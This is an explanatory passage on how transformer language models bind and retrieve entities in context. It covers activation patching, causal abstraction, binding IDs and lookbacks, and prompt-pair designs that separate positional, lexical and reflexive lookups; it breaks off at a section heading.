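# How language models combine positional, lexical and reflexive lookups of bound entities

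## Binding, retrieval and activation patching

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. To answer questions about the text, it has to keep track of which things in the text belong together. For example, given the sentence "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?", a capable model puts most of its probability on "tea". "Ale", "jam" and "pie" would be equally good English, so something inside the network must tie "tea" to "Tim". Researchers call this association *binding* and its later use to produce an answer *retrieval*.

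Binding differs from factual memory because it concerns the text at hand. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) give a model two sentences, saying that Alice lives in the capital city of France and that Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and ask which city Bob lives in. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but not the fact that Bob lives there, which is true only in this passage. The model has to represent that association in its *activations*, the vectors (lists of numbers) that it computes for each input.

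Researchers disputed whether neural networks could perform binding long before language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the networks of the day lacked the structured representations that thought requires. If a network only activates a unit for each word, it represents "Ann loves Joe" and "Joe loves Ann" identically. The four-clause list has the same problem, since its four names and four foods can be paired in 24 ways and the eight words alone don't determine which is right. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying a vector for each role by a vector for whatever fills it, then adding the products, so that one representation holds every pairing. Today's language models learn some solution during training rather than having such a scheme built in, so researchers need experiments to find out what it is.

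### The task and its vocabulary

The four-clause list comes from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025). Each clause contains one *entity group*, such as (Ann, ale) or (Tim, tea), and *n* is the number of groups in the prompt, here four. The *query entity* is the entity named in the question, and the *target entity* is the member of the same group that answers it. In "What does Tim love?" the query entity is "Tim" and the target entity is "tea". In "Who loves tea?" the roles are swapped.

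The *target slot* (t_entity in the literature) is the target's position within its group. It is 2 for "What does Tim love?" and 1 for "Who loves tea?" It is separate from the group's position in the list, which for Tim's group is fourth of four whichever question is asked.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote ten templates of this kind, one with two entities per group and nine with three. A three-entity prompt might describe a festival where John played rock on the piano and Mary played pop on the guitar, then end with a question about what kind of music Mary played on the guitar. The question contains two members of the group, and the answer is the third. Each list has 3 to 20 groups, and no entity appears in more than one group, so every question has exactly one right answer.

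### How a transformer processes the list

The models are all transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the revision as

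$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of that layer's attention, and $f_i^l$ is the contribution of its feed-forward network. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. This running sum, carried along at each token from the bottom of the stack to the top, is the *residual stream*. After the last layer the network converts the residual stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token. If the answer is to be "tea", whatever singles out "tea" must have reached the final token by then.

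It can get there only through attention. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Attention moves information from one token's stream into another's. An attention head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions, turns the degrees of match into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted mixture of values to the stream at the position that issued the query. The key works like a label on a drawer, the value like the contents and the query like a search term. (The shared word is unfortunate. An attention query is a vector that every token produces, while the query entity is a word in the question.)

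A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) writes this rule as $A_{ij} = 0$ for $j > i$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$.

This has two consequences for the list. First, the question comes last, so the vectors at "Ann", "ale" and the rest are the same whatever the question is, and the network has to record all four pairings before the question indicates which one matters. Second, information within a clause moves only forward. "Tea" follows "Tim", so attention can copy information about Tim into the stream at "tea", but it can't copy information about tea into the stream at "Tim".

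Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a head at the final token could answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for a token that carries the label "Tim" and finding it at "tea". The same search fails for "Who loves tea?", because the token "Tim" in the list cannot carry the label "tea". A model that answers both questions correctly needs another way to answer at least one of them.

### Activation patching, step by step

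The architecture limits the possible routes without settling which one a trained model uses. To find out, researchers alter the computation midway and watch the answer. *Activation patching*, also known as an *interchange intervention*, replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. With the four-clause list it could go like this:

1. Run the model on the *original prompt*, the list followed by "What does Tim love?", and check that it answers "tea".
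2. Run it on a *counterfactual prompt*, the same list followed by "What does Joe love?", and save the residual stream at the final token after some chosen layer.
3. Run the original prompt again. At the chosen layer, overwrite the final token's vector with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Read off the new answer.

Suppose the model now answers "jam". The list is the same in both prompts, and the patch replaced only one token's vector. The saved vector must therefore have carried enough information to make the model answer a question about Tim as if it were about Joe.

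Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and recommend repeating it across all the components of interest. This kind of sweep shows how information moves through the model. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports one with sentences such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the model should supply "linguist". The patch that changes the answer is at the subject word in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

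The layer at which a binding experiment patches activations determines what it can test. In gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the final token carries information for finding the answer in layers 16 to 18 and the answer itself in later layers. Patching those later layers transplants a finished answer without showing how the model found it. The team therefore patches at the last layer before this change, the *retrieval layer*, which differs from model to model but stays the same across tasks.

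### What a changed answer proves

A switch from "tea" to "jam" shows that the patched vector was *sufficient* to redirect the answer, given everything else in the original run, but not that it was necessary. An unchanged answer does not prove that the vector was irrelevant, although *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes it to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, an output can depend on A *and* B together, so patching A alone changes nothing even though A matters. Redundancy can also hide an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70 per cent of what a disabled component had contributed. In the example above, later layers can still attend to the untouched word "Tim" in the question, so an answer of "tea" after patching would not prove that the final token's vector played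 no part.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both questions ask what somebody loves, so a component that marks the answer as a food would contribute equally to both runs, and patching would not detect it. The findings hold for the kinds of prompt the experimenters used. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can change which parts of a model appear important.

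An effect measured by patching one site may change when another part of the model changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give the example of a head whose patch shifts the output by 0.5. Patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether the patch would still have that effect after an upstream head had changed. When they tested this on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, the effect changed only slightly, by a median of 2.62 per cent of its typical size, but this was a single circuit and a different task. Patching the final token while holding the list's own vectors fixed does not show what would happen if those vectors changed too.

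A more basic worry is that the patched network may be in a state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily this happens when an experimenter swaps part of a vector. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They measured such departures in several standard methods, including a replication of an intervention from Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others could activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text and produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues add that a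 departure does not by itself invalidate a method.

It is only partly known how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that almost no successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models (at most 0.8 per cent) depended on individual units operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of the successes on a grammar task depended on such activity, but only for a method that searches for an effective direction after the experimenter has ruled out the genuine one. Their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its usual range.

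The final-token experiments on binding largely avoid this problem. They involve no search, and they copy a whole vector that the model produced on a real prompt, so they don't mix coordinates the way the disc example does. However, combining that vector with the other tokens' vectors, which come from a different prompt, may be unnatural.

### Small programs as hypotheses

A *causal model* can make precise the vague claim that the patched vector carried "enough to turn the question into one about Joe". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, together with a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. In practice, it is a small program with named intermediate steps. We intervene on it by overriding one variable's rule, holding that variable at a chosen value and letting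 the rest of the program run.

The simplest illustration, from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), is a hypothetical network that adds three numbers. It might work like a program that computes $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the program outputs 6. If we replace $S$ with its value on the input (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis is that some location in the network has the same role as $S$. To test it, the experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3), patches in the vector that this location holds on (4, 5, 6), and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

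If the network and the program agree for every pair of inputs, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simplified description that stays correct when someone intervenes on the network's internal activations. This is a stronger result than a probe can provide. A probe is a classifier that predicts a quantity such as $x + y$ from the network's vectors, and it can succeed even where the network doesn't use that quantity.

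Real networks rarely match a program perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores a program by the proportion of interventions after which its output matches the network's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use a finer measure, which compares the full probability distribution over the possible answers.

A program for the four-clause list might find the group that contains the query entity, store that group's number in a variable $P$, and return the target from group $P$. For "What does Tim love?" it sets $P = 4$ and returns "tea". Overriding $P$ with 2, the value for the question about Joe, makes it return "jam", as the imagined network did after patching.

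The agreement doesn't show how the model finds the answer. A program that stored the name "Joe" and looked up Joe's partner would also return "jam", and so would one that stored a direct reference to the word "jam". All of them answer every unaltered question correctly, and the pair of prompts about Tim and Joe cannot distinguish them. The model could be using the clause's place in the list, the word in the question, or a pointer that originates at the answer itself.

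## Experiments on short lists and the case for lookup by order

By 2025 the prevailing view was that a model finds a bound entity by its group's position in the list. On this view, a model asked "What does Tim love?" uses "Tim" to locate the fourth group, then uses that position to retrieve "tea". This is the *positional lookup*, which the literature calls the positional mechanism. The evidence came from interventions on lists of two to seven groups.

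### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same internal tag, a *binding ID*. To answer where Bob lives, it finds the place whose tag matches Bob's. The tag depends on the pair's position in the list and not on who or what is in the pair, so the first pair gets the same tag in any list and the second gets a different one.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b, with two people and two countries. They changed the vectors at the names and countries in the list, at every layer at once. When they replaced the vectors at the first country with those from the first country of another passage, the model assigned the new country to Alice and kept Bob's the same. The link between Alice and her country therefore did not depend on which country it was.

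To isolate the tag, they assumed that the vector at a country is a sum,

$$Z = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country $a$ and $b(k)$ is the tag of pair number $k$. Averaging over many passages and subtracting the mean vector at the first country from the mean vector at the second cancels the countries and leaves $b(2) - b(1)$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. If the tags do the binding, Alice should now live in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy, scored by the original pairing, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Switching the tags on the names instead had the same effect, and switching both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

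This is evidence for lookup by order because the difference vector is an average. It contains nothing specific to Bob or Thailand, only what second pairs have in common and first pairs lack.

The tag is separate from a token's location in the text. These models encode location by a rotation that attention applies when it compares two tokens, so an experimenter can make attention treat a vector as if it were elsewhere in the text. Swapping the apparent locations of the two names hardly affected the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to a general bias towards later items. The model seems to fix the tag while reading the list, and the tag then stays with the vector even when the vector is moved.

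Switching tags also worked with three pairs, more reliably in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. Tags carried over between tasks. On the three-pair capitals task, where guessing gives 33 per cent, accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own tags, 80 per cent with tags from sentences about favourite fruits, and 71 per cent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes.

Feng and Steinhardt found one exception when they gave tulu-13b, a fine-tuned model, a multiple-choice task that assigned one letter to "Positive" and another to "Negative". They replaced the vectors at the ends of the two option lines with those from a prompt that had the letters exchanged. The text at those tokens and the order of the options were the same in both prompts, so a binding ID would have been the same too. Yet the replacement almost completely reversed which letter the model gave, so the vector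 at the option must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*, and it was an early sign that a model can use information other than order.

### Seven boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) were the first to use longer lists, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave LLaMA-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it seven clauses of the form "The apple is in Box F", followed by "Box F contains the". They changed the outputs of individual attention heads rather than whole residual-stream vectors, and traced the computation to 72 heads in four groups.

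One set of attention heads, at the first mention of the box label, gathers information about the label's clause. A second set, at the label in the question, reads that information and computes the position of the correct object. A third set passes the position to the final token, where a fourth set uses it to attend to the object and retrieve the word.

To find out what each set of heads transmits, the team patched head outputs between prompts with no boxes or objects in common. Suppose the original list puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The other prompt lists a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. Patching a head that transmits position should change the answer from "document" to "cross", the third object in the original list. A separate pair of prompts tested for the box label, and another for the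 object. Most heads in the two middle sets (14 of 20 and 5 of 7) encoded position, and the fetching heads encoded the object. These heads had the same roles in the fine-tuned models.

Prakash and colleagues report a faithfulness of 1.00 for this circuit. This means that the 72 heads alone, with the outputs of all other heads replaced by their averages, answered as accurately as the whole model, which was right only 66 per cent of the time. It does not mean that position predicted every patched answer. Heads outside the circuit also contributed, since disabling the position-passing heads reduced the circuit's accuracy to 2 per cent but the full model's only to 23 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

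Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the order code itself. They collected the vector at the box label in the question from each of 1,000 seven-box prompts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the labels' vectors lay along one direction in the order their boxes had appeared. They call what this direction represents an *ordering ID*, a code for an entity's place in the order, regardless of the word that names it. They found similar patterns in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5, Pythia and one of the fine-tuned models from the earlier box experiments.

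They then moved the vector along that direction to see whether the answer would follow. At layer 8 they replaced the vector $x$ of the first box's label with

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v)$$

where $B$ projects the vector onto the small subspace that contains the order direction, $B^{\top}$ maps the result back, $v$ is the size of one step, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the change. In one prompt the boxes held, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, and the question was about the coffee box. One step made the model answer "stone" and two made it answer "map". Three steps gave "map" again, and four to six gave "string", "watch" and "meat". Averaged over prompts, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place.

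Dai and colleagues attribute the repeated "map" and the missing "coat" to the geometry of the code. Each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within one range or skip the next. This is plausible, but a second signal favouring some other object would also produce misses, and the experiment could not rule out either explanation.

Two controls clarify what the direction represents. The first added filler such as "I see that" before the list, which shifts every token without changing the order of the boxes. The length of the filler had almost no correlation with position along the direction, so the code is ordinal, as binding IDs had suggested. The second control removed the relation between box and object by using sentences that put an apple in one place and Box E somewhere else. The order codes of apple and box still matched almost as well as before.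 The direction therefore records order of mention, which the model can use for binding because an object and its box have the same place in the order in lists like the original ones. The code becomes more complex when that pattern fails. In a shorter paper from March 2025 with the same title, Dai and colleagues put three objects in one box and needed more than 20 dimensions to recover the places of all three from the box's vector.

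### The lookback

The order code still needed a mechanism that could use it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, described one in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and also reported results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Their stories have two characters, each of whom fills a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. They call the mechanism a *lookback*. It has four steps:

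1. A token early in the text holds a piece of reference information, the *source reference*. An example is the code for "first character".
2. Attention copies the reference into the residual stream of a later token in the story. This copy is the *address*. Beside it, in the same stream, is the content that the model may need later, the *payload*.
3. Attention also copies the reference to a token that comes later still, in or after the question. This copy is the *pointer*.
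4. At that later token, the pointer produces an attention query and the address produces a key. The two match, so attention carries the payload forward.

The two copies only have to match strongly after the attention head transforms them, so they need not be identical. The model can therefore store labelled content before it reaches the question, and the question then supplies a matching label.

The belief stories need two lookbacks in a row. Suppose Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla and her container. In the *binding lookback*, the token "coffee" holds the order codes of Carla and her container as its address, and its own order code ("second drink") as its payload. The question supplies a pointer with the same character and container codes, and attention brings "second drink" to the final token. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes the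 pointer and matches the copy of that code at "coffee", so attention brings the word "coffee" to the final token.

Prakash and colleagues tested each part on 80 stories that the model answered correctly. For the answer lookback, they ran a second story in which Carla comes first, both drinks are new and hers is tea, then patched its final-token vector into the original run. From layer 56 onwards the patched model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the answer. Between layers 34 and 52 it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector at those layers evidently encoded "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

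The team located the address with a different patch. They took a story with the same two sentences in reverse order and copied the vector at each drink to the same drink in the original. This left the words unchanged but gave "beer" the codes for second place and "coffee" those for first. When asked about Carla, who was still second in the original, the model answered "beer" if the patch was at layers 33 to 38.

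They found the source reference at the characters and containers themselves, in layers 20 to 34, but only when they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the patch changed the address and the pointer together, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same.

This is strong evidence for lookup by order when there are two groups. In the first patch, order and the name in the question pointed to different answers. Both stories ask about Carla, so a lookup by her name would still have returned "coffee". But the lookback is a general pattern that doesn't require the reference to be an order code. A copy of the name "Carla" stored at "coffee" would work just as well as an address, and tulu-13b seemed to do something similar with its letters.

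### What short lists leave open

A list of two groups has no middle, and a list of three has only one group between its ends. Two-group experiments therefore cannot show whether a model tracks order precisely at the ends of a list but vaguely in the middle, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found with lists of up to 20 groups. The two seven-group experiments might have shown this, and their results were less clean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues judge that position alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly in both.

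Scoring by accuracy can also hide weaker signals. When accuracy under the original pairing falls to 3 per cent, the order code has outweighed everything else in 97 per cent of trials, but a weaker signal based on the name could still be present in all of them. That signal might determine the answer on a longer list, where the order code is less decisive.

The choice of question also limited the evidence. In the capitals task and the belief stories, the answer is the last entity in its group, as in "What does Tim love?" In the box lists, the object comes before the label, as in "Who loves tea?", so a search for the label cannot find the object directly. A model might well use different lookups in the two cases. Feng and Steinhardt did vary which entity the question asked for. Their shapes task asked for the first entity, and an appendix with groups of name, country and hobby asked for each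 in turn, with nearly perfect results. But those lists had only two or three groups, and nobody ran the same comparison on a longer list.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) still uses the two-pair test. Li and Webb trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". They computed the mean vector at the final token for questions about each pair, then subtracted one mean and added the other. They estimated the means on half of the entities and tested them on the other half. In both a transformer the size of GPT-2 small and a network without attention, the answer switched to the other pair's attribute in 100 per cent of trials.

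Using held-out entities improves the test because the means cannot contain anything about names that were not used to compute them, so the switch must come from a code that all first pairs or all second pairs share. But averaging also removes any code specific to a name, so the test would find an order code whether or not the network also had a name-based lookup. A network without attention also passes the test, so the test does not show that a lookback uses the code. Li and Webb also patched individual heads between sequences that list the same two pairs in opposite orders, and found two heads in the transformer's first layer that transmit the pair's place. This separates place from name, though again with only two places.

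Two groups are too few to distinguish lookup by order from lookup by pointer. In a small example, the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" with the question "What does Joe love?", so the answer is "jam". The counterfactual prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves jam" with the same question, so the answer is "ale". Patching copies the final token's vector at the retrieval layer from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the vector encodes "first group", the model will return the food in the first group of the original list, which is "ale". If it encodes a pointer to the word "ale", the model will find that word in the original list and also return "ale". Only a lookup by the name "Joe" would return "jam". An answer of "ale" is therefore evidence against lookup by name, but it doesn't show which of the other two lookups the model used.

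Using new foods in the counterfactual, as the belief study did with its drinks, removes the ambiguity. But the pointer would then lead to a word that is not in the original list, so the experiment could not detect a pointer even if the model normally used one. Patching between box lists that have nothing in common has the same weakness, and there the label has nothing to match either.

Keeping the foods and reversing the whole list, to "Joe loves jam, Ann loves ale", separates order from the pointer. Order now predicts "ale" and the pointer predicts "jam". But the name also predicts "jam", and the model would give the same answer if the patch had no effect. Two groups allow only two answers. At least four groups are needed for order, name and pointer to each predict a different answer, all distinct from the unpatched one.

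## Three hypotheses and the prompt pairs that tell them apart

Correct answers to ordinary prompts don't reveal which lookup a model uses, and its errors are too rare to help much. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities* that accuracy stays above 98 per cent as the list of entities gets longer. To tell the lookups apart, they wrote each one as a small program, worked out what it would return after an intervention, and built pairs of prompts for which the three programs return different words.

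### Three programs with one variable each

Each program is a causal model with a single intermediate variable. For the four-clause list and the question "What does Tim love?", the programs are:

| Lookup | Stored variable | Value | How the program finds the answer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | $P$, the index of the group that contains the query entity | 4 | Go to group $P$ and return its target | The list has fewer than $P$ groups |
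| Lexical | $L$, the query entity | Tim | Find the group that contains $L$ and return its target | $L$ is not in the list |
| Reflexive | $R$, the target entity | tea | Find $R$ in the list and return it | $R$ is not in the list |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write $G_i^j$ for entity $j$ in group $i$. If $s$ is the target slot, the positional program returns $G_P^s$, and the lexical program returns $G_i^s$ for whichever group $i$ contains $L$. The reflexive program doesn't need the slot, because $R$ identifies one entity.

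$R$ identifies "tea" well enough for attention to find it in the list, but doesn't yet make the model output "tea". Similarly, a library shelfmark identifies a book and leads a reader to it, but the reader still has to fetch the book. If the list doesn't contain "tea", the search finds nothing.

The positional program doesn't have this problem. Every list of twenty groups has a second group, whatever words are in it, so a stored 2 always leads to some answer. But the program assumes that $P$ is an exact whole number, while a network stores a vector. The vectors for neighbouring places in a long list might be hard to tell apart, so the network's positional lookup could return the target of a neighbouring group, which the program never does.

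### Why a model might need a pointer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues justify the reflexive lookup by the direction of attention, which prevents "Tim" in the list from carrying the label "tea". For the question "Who loves tea?", a pointer gets round this in four steps:

1. While the model reads the list, attention copies a code that identifies "Tim" forward into the residual stream at "tea".
2. In the question, the word "tea" attends to the earlier "tea" and fetches this code.
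3. The final token collects the code from the question.
4. The final token uses the code as an attention query. The query matches the key at "Tim" in the list, and attention brings back the word itself.

The team calls the lookup reflexive because the code originates at "Tim" and leads back to "Tim". In the terms of the belief experiments, these are two lookbacks in a row. In step 2, the shared reference is "tea" and the payload is Tim's code, which is the reference in step 4.

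The team checked part of this route by preventing chosen tokens from attending to others. Without this blocking, the model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly. For questions whose target comes first in its group, the team stopped the query entity in the question from attending to the same word in the list and to the token just after it. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent, while blocking its attention to the other entities in the group had no effect. For questions whose target comes second, accuracy was still 90 per cent when the team stopped the query entity from attending to any entity in the list. These results fit the proposal, in which "Tim" in the question is already the label that a lexical lookup needs, whereas at "tea" the model first has to fetch something from the list. The experiment doesn't identify what the model fetches, which could be a pointer, the group's order code or a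 copy of the word "Tim".

The argument from the direction of attention is also slightly weaker than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest. They write that the lexical lookup "is not possible" when the query entity comes after the target. This is true if the lookup has to end at the target's own token. But the "tea" token in the list could hold a copy of the word "Tim", and attention from the final token could find "tea" and read the copy there. This would still be a lexical lookup, because the network would find the stored query entity and retrieve its partner. The restriction on attention explains why pointers would be useful to a model, but it doesn't show that any trained model uses them.

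The same restriction applies to pointers in the other direction. For "What does Tim love?", the pointer would originate at "tea", but information from "tea" cannot reach the earlier "Tim", where the lookup from the question's "Tim" would read it. In groups of two, we should therefore expect the lexical lookup when the target comes second and the reflexive lookup when it comes first. In groups of three, a question about the middle entity names one entity on each side of it, so both lookups are available. The shares the team measured broadly follow this pattern.

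### A pair of prompts with four different predictions

The main design, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call TargetRebind, gives the target in the question a new partner and a new place. Their leading example uses these two prompts:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
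| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The experimenter patches the final token's vector at the retrieval layer from the counterfactual run into the original run. In the counterfactual run, Ann's group is second, the query entity is "Ann" and the target is "pie", so the three programs hold $P = 2$, $L = \text{Ann}$ and $R = \text{pie}$. The model then applies whatever the patched vector encodes to the original list.

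If the vector encodes a position, the model looks up the second group in the original list, which is Joe's, and answers "jam". If it encodes the name "Ann", the model finds Ann in the first group of that list and answers "ale", even though she was paired with "pie" in the counterfactual list. If it encodes a pointer to "pie", the model finds "pie" in the third group of the original list, which is Pete's, and answers "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model still answers the question about Tim with "tea".

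The four predictions differ because the counterfactual list separates Ann's name, her place and the pointer to her food, which normally lead to the same group. Ann has moved from first place to second, so her name and her place lead to different groups in the original list. Her food has changed from "ale" to "pie", so her name and the pointer to her food also lead to different groups. "Pie" has moved from third place to second, which separates the pointer from the place. Tim and his tea are the same in both lists, and neither the new question nor its answer involves them.

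In this example, the target comes last in its group. If the argument about the direction of attention is right, "pie" should be an uncommon answer, and a test of the reflexive lookup should mostly use questions such as "Who loves tea?"

A second example from the same paper uses objects and boxes:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | bottle, Box C | bottle, Box Q |
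| Group 2 | pen, Box A | ball, Box A |
| Group 3 | ball, Box Q | pen, Box C |
| Group 4 | rock, Box N | rock, Box N |
| Question | Which box is the rock in? | Which box is the pen in? |
| Correct answer | N | C |

The pen is third in the counterfactual list, and the third box in the original list is Q, so the positional lookup predicts Q. The original list puts the pen in Box A, so the lexical lookup predicts A. The reflexive lookup predicts C, the counterfactual answer. If the patch has no effect, the answer remains N. In the food example, the reflexive prediction came later in the original list than the positional one. Here the reflexive prediction is at the start and the positional prediction is near the end. Across many such pairs, a model with a general preference for early or late groups would not consistently favour one lookup.

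### The general rule

Two exchanges produce both examples. Let group $i$ of the original list be $(q_i, t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the entity that a question about the group asks for, and let $a$ be the index of the group in the original question. Choose three further indices, $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, all different from each other and from $a$. Then copy the list and make these changes:

1. Exchange $q_{i_P}$ with $q_{i_L}$.
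2. Exchange $t_{i_P}$ with $t_{i_R}$.
3. Ask about $q_{i_L}$.

Group $i_P$ of the new list is $(q_{i_L}, t_{i_R})$, and the question asks about this group. After patching, the model should answer $t_{i_P}$ if it uses the positional lookup, $t_{i_L}$ if it uses the lexical lookup and $t_{i_R}$ if it uses the reflexive lookup. If the patch has no effect, the answer remains $t_a$. The example with foods has $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$, and the example with boxes has $i_P = 3$, $i_L = 2$ and $i_R = 1$. Both have $a = 4$.

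When a group has three entities, the question names two of them. The lexical lookup predicts a single answer only if both named entities come from the same original group, so the first exchange has to move them together.

Each index can take any value from 1 to $n$, so each lookup can be tested at the start, middle and end of the list. A list of twenty groups allows $20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 = 116{,}280$ choices of the four indices. The experimenter can fix two of the predictions and move only the third, or average over all choices so that the results don't depend on particular positions. The wording of the list can stay the same throughout.

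Because the indices must differ, $i_P$ can't point to the last group when the original question is about that group. The positional lookup is most reliable for the first and last groups, so trials with an original question about either end leave out one of its best cases. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues sorted their results by the group in the original question, they noticed that the positional share dips slightly in these trials. The dip isn't evidence that a model relies less on order when the original question is about the last group.

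### Counting the answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate many such pairs, patch each one, and count how often the answer matches each lookup's prediction. That count, as a percentage of patched trials, is the lookup's *mechanism share*. In a list of twenty groups, the three lookups and the original answer account for four possible answers. The team calls the other sixteen *mixed* outcomes. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) reuses the design with 1,000 pairs for each combination of task and question, and calls the same outcomes "unknown".

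Long lists make a chance match less likely. A model that picked one of four foods at random would match the positional prediction in 25 per cent of trials, and it would never produce a mixed outcome, because every food in the list matches one of the predictions. With twenty groups, the chance rate is 5 per cent. A lexical share of 20 per cent would be below the chance rate in the four-clause example but four times the chance rate in a list of twenty.

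The count is stricter for the positional lookup than for the others. An answer from the group beside $i_P$ counts as mixed even if a slightly imprecise encoding of order produced it, so the positional share includes only exact hits and can understate how much order matters. A near miss can also land on another lookup's prediction. If the indices are random, $i_L$ is directly beside $i_P$ in one trial out of ten in a list of twenty, and a positional error toward $i_L$ then looks like a lexical success. The team has to examine where the mixed outcomes fall to estimate how common these near misses are.

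### The tasks and the models

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used ten tasks to find out whether the earlier results depended on the choice of task and question. The tasks are called boxes, music, people and objects, filling liquids, transportation, sports events, space observations, biology experiment, chemistry experiment, and programming dictionary. Most of the three-entity tasks combine a person, a thing, and a place or instrument, as when Mary plays hockey at the stadium or John observes an asteroid with a radar. The programming task puts its groups in Python dictionaries, each with a variable name, a person, and a country.

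The team asks for every entity in turn. In the sports task, the question can be who played hockey at the stadium, what Mary played there, or where she played it. Nine tasks have three target slots and one has two, which makes 29 combinations, a count that Enouen and Galhotra state. Varying the slot is an important test because the lexical and reflexive lookups should depend on which slot is asked for. Changing the topic from hockey to asteroids is a weaker test, since most of the sentences have much the same grammar.

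The nine models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran all nine on the boxes and music tasks, but only gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it on the other eight tasks, which covers 34 of the 90 possible pairings of model and task. Most of their evidence on larger models therefore comes from two tasks. Enouen and Galhotra later tested all nine, along with thirteen other models, on the full set of 29 combinations.

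### Choosing the layer

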